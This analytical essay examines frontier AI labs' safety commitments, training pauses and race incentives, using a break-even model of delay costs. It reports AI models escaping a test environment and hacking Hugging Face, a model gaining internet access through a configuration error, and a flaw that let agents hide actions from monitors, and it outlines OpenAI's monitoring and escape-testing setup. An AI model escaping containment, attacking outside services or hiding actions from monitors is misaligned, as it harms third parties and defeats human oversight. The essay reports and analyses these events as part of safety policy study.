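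Anthropic presented the April change as a clarification, but it chose the reading of the definition that is harder to meet. Its engineers report a fourfold productivity gain, which might have met the easier reading if the figure is accurate. Each time the definition narrows, Anthropic's promises to delay take effect later.

Anthropic plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers whatever other companies do. The newer classifiers add only about 1% to its computing costs. By contrast, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing model weights, but it won't commit to meeting that standard alone. This roughly matches Gan's model, which predicts that labs will adopt cheap measures on their own but need a common rule for expensive ones.

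The division has exceptions, because Anthropic also took on some costly work alone. It promised ambitious security research projects, which it had launched by April, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. But its goals for improving safeguards are public targets that it will grade itself against, and it explicitly declined to call them hard commitments.

Anthropic also kept the option of pausing, confirming in its April update that it remained free to do so in any circumstances. By July its policy stated that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the three commitments don't cover. Rivals can't rely on that as they could on a promise, so it gives them less reason to hold back.

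### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Almost a year earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to include a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

The clause requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If OpenAI kept to these conditions, it would relax its safeguards only part of the way to a careless rival's level. The clause therefore lowers the tolerable tax without removing it, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the conditions.

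OpenAI's clause applies after a rival has released a dangerous system, while Anthropic's promise to delay lapses as soon as its lead is too small, even if its rivals have done nothing reckless. OpenAI's August and September 2026 posts about safeguards describe stricter requirements and do not cite the clause.

Accounts differ on how closely OpenAI's internal practice matched its documents. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains.

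### OpenAI stops training twice

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI responded by stopping research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI says the engineering work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

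On 7 August, OpenAI also concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the Critical level of OpenAI's framework. It slowed Astra's development and told the White House it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

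The largest run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI put new security requirements in place. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, and judged its safeguards good enough for release, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

Less than three weeks later, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and also stopped using them internally. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

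The pauses ended, but OpenAI still monitors its strongest models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the monitored work.

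Gan's baseline lab spends half its computing power on capability research. If all of that research were monitored, OpenAI's monitoring overhead would delay the lab by about a month over an 18-month takeoff. If half were monitored, the delay would be about 16 days. A leader seven weeks ahead in a sharp contest (κ = 1) would accept a total delay of 23 days, so monitoring alone could take up most or all of that. Anthropic cut the overhead of a similar layered system by more than 95%, so OpenAI's may also fall.

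This spending hasn't removed every weakness. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from its monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

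### Calls to slow everyone down

In September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the company heads who backed him included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking Washington to support international work on the tools needed for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

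The White House accord that followed that month doesn't limit speed, so it leaves untouched the choice that Amodei had asked companies to make.

Amodei also announced a delay on 30 November. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The delay is at least six weeks and doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

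Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders. Moving people off capability research could slow the company beyond the six-week delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called the postponement substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. OpenAI had resumed training two months before he announced the delay.

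Amodei also proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before training new frontier models, admit independent evaluators, and accept limits on speed and on the use of AI to improve itself. It would let regulators block training or internal use as well as releases.

OpenAI published its own proposal within hours. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with companies proving that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each threshold. OpenAI argued that common standards would spare careful companies a competitive disadvantage. It cited its own pause, which it said hurt its competitive position and which it undertook without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

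The proposal does not settle how it would be enforced. As its measure, OpenAI favours perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable.

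RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than risk losing human control of the future. Taken literally, this position sets no limit on the alignment tax OpenAI would accept. Anthropic's original pledge also set no limit, and it lasted less than two and a half years.

### How much risk the delays would have to remove

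If a company accepted a delay, the break-even formula also shows what the company must have believed to justify it. The table gives the reduction in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, that would make each delay worthwhile. It assumes that the safety work makes a victory 95% safe, that losing is worth nothing and that a delay sets the company's progress back by its full length.

| Delay | Level rivals, κ = 0.075 | Level rivals, κ = 1 | Three months ahead, κ = 0.075 | Three months ahead, κ = 1 |
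|---|---|---|---|---|
| **11 days (OpenAI, September)** | 1.3 | 17 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| **Two weeks (OpenAI, August)** | 1.6 | 21 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| **Six weeks (Anthropic, November)** | 4.9 | 57 | 4.4 | 12 |

In a loose contest, every delay is easy to justify. In a sharp contest between evenly matched rivals, Anthropic's six-week delay would have to remove 57 points of risk, and few people would claim that six weeks of work could do that. If Anthropic was acting on a calculation like this one, it must have thought that it was ahead, that a few weeks matter little, or that losing is worth something. If losing is worth 0.5, the delay would have to remove 27 points.

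The companies probably lost less progress than these dates suggest. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during its August pause, and researchers can develop new methods while a large run is on hold.

### Concern about catastrophe or concern about the company

A developer stopped its most important training runs twice in three months, which refutes the strongest form of the race claim, that competition makes developers abandon every costly safeguard. The pauses are weaker evidence about how large a tax companies will accept to prevent a catastrophe, because they also protected the companies themselves.

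After its models broke into other companies' systems, OpenAI had reasons to stop that were unrelated to losing control of a future superintelligence. Another break-in could bring lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. By 10 August, American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

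These private losses alone can be enough to make a developer pause. Suppose a two-week pause removes no risk of catastrophe, the developer is level with its rival, and its victory would have an 80% chance of being safe. If losing the race is worth nothing, the pause lowers the developer's expected utility by 0.007 at κ = 0.075 and by 0.09 at κ = 1. It will still pause if another breach would lower its utility by more than that. A company with no competitors would make the same choice, so such a pause is weak evidence about the race.

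Private costs explain Anthropic's delay less well, if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it. They also don't fully explain why OpenAI slowed Astra, which had not attacked anyone, although a harmful release would have damaged OpenAI too. Anthropic may have had other motives. Amodei announced the delay in the same essay that called for a law binding every company, and a visible sacrifice makes that call more credible. Part of the delay was to improve the security of Anthropic's model weights, which protects the public and also protects Anthropic's lead from theft.

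These delays are also limited evidence because they were short and OpenAI and Anthropic are at or near the front, where the models predict the most room for safety work. The longest delay was six weeks, while Amodei thinks the leading American companies are a few months apart. Anthropic's rewritten policy promises a delay only while the company has a lead, which suggests that it doesn't expect to accept much longer delays on its own. The evidence therefore supports the view that companies near the front can tolerate a tax of several weeks, but gives little support for one of many months.

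### Evidence that would settle it

A long pause by a company that was clearly behind would be much stronger evidence of concern about catastrophe, particularly if no breach came first. So would a delay that continued after a rival overtook the company. A pause that ended early because a rival was about to release a better model would support the race claim instead, even if the company said its safeguards were ready.

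Outsiders can't easily use public statements to tell these cases apart. When a pause begins, an evaluator working inside the company could record the conditions for restarting, then later check whether the company met or relaxed them. The evaluator could also compare the planned and actual dates of the next model to see how much the pause delayed it.

Another test is whether companies keep safeguards that bring them little private benefit. Preventing break-ins protects a company's customers and reputation every day, while guarding against a model that might secretly sabotage its successors matters mainly if a rare disaster would otherwise follow. If companies kept paying for the first kind of protection but cut the second when a rival caught up, private costs would be the better explanation. OpenAI's monitoring covers both, so it would be useful to see whether the company still spends 20%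 on it once lawmakers and the press lose interest.

Anthropic's postponed training run is an early test of how much delay it will accept under competition. If a rival takes a clear lead before January and Anthropic still waits until it has met its higher standard, competition is constraining it less than its February policy implied. If it starts the run on schedule with the security work unfinished, six weeks was probably close to the longest delay it would accept.
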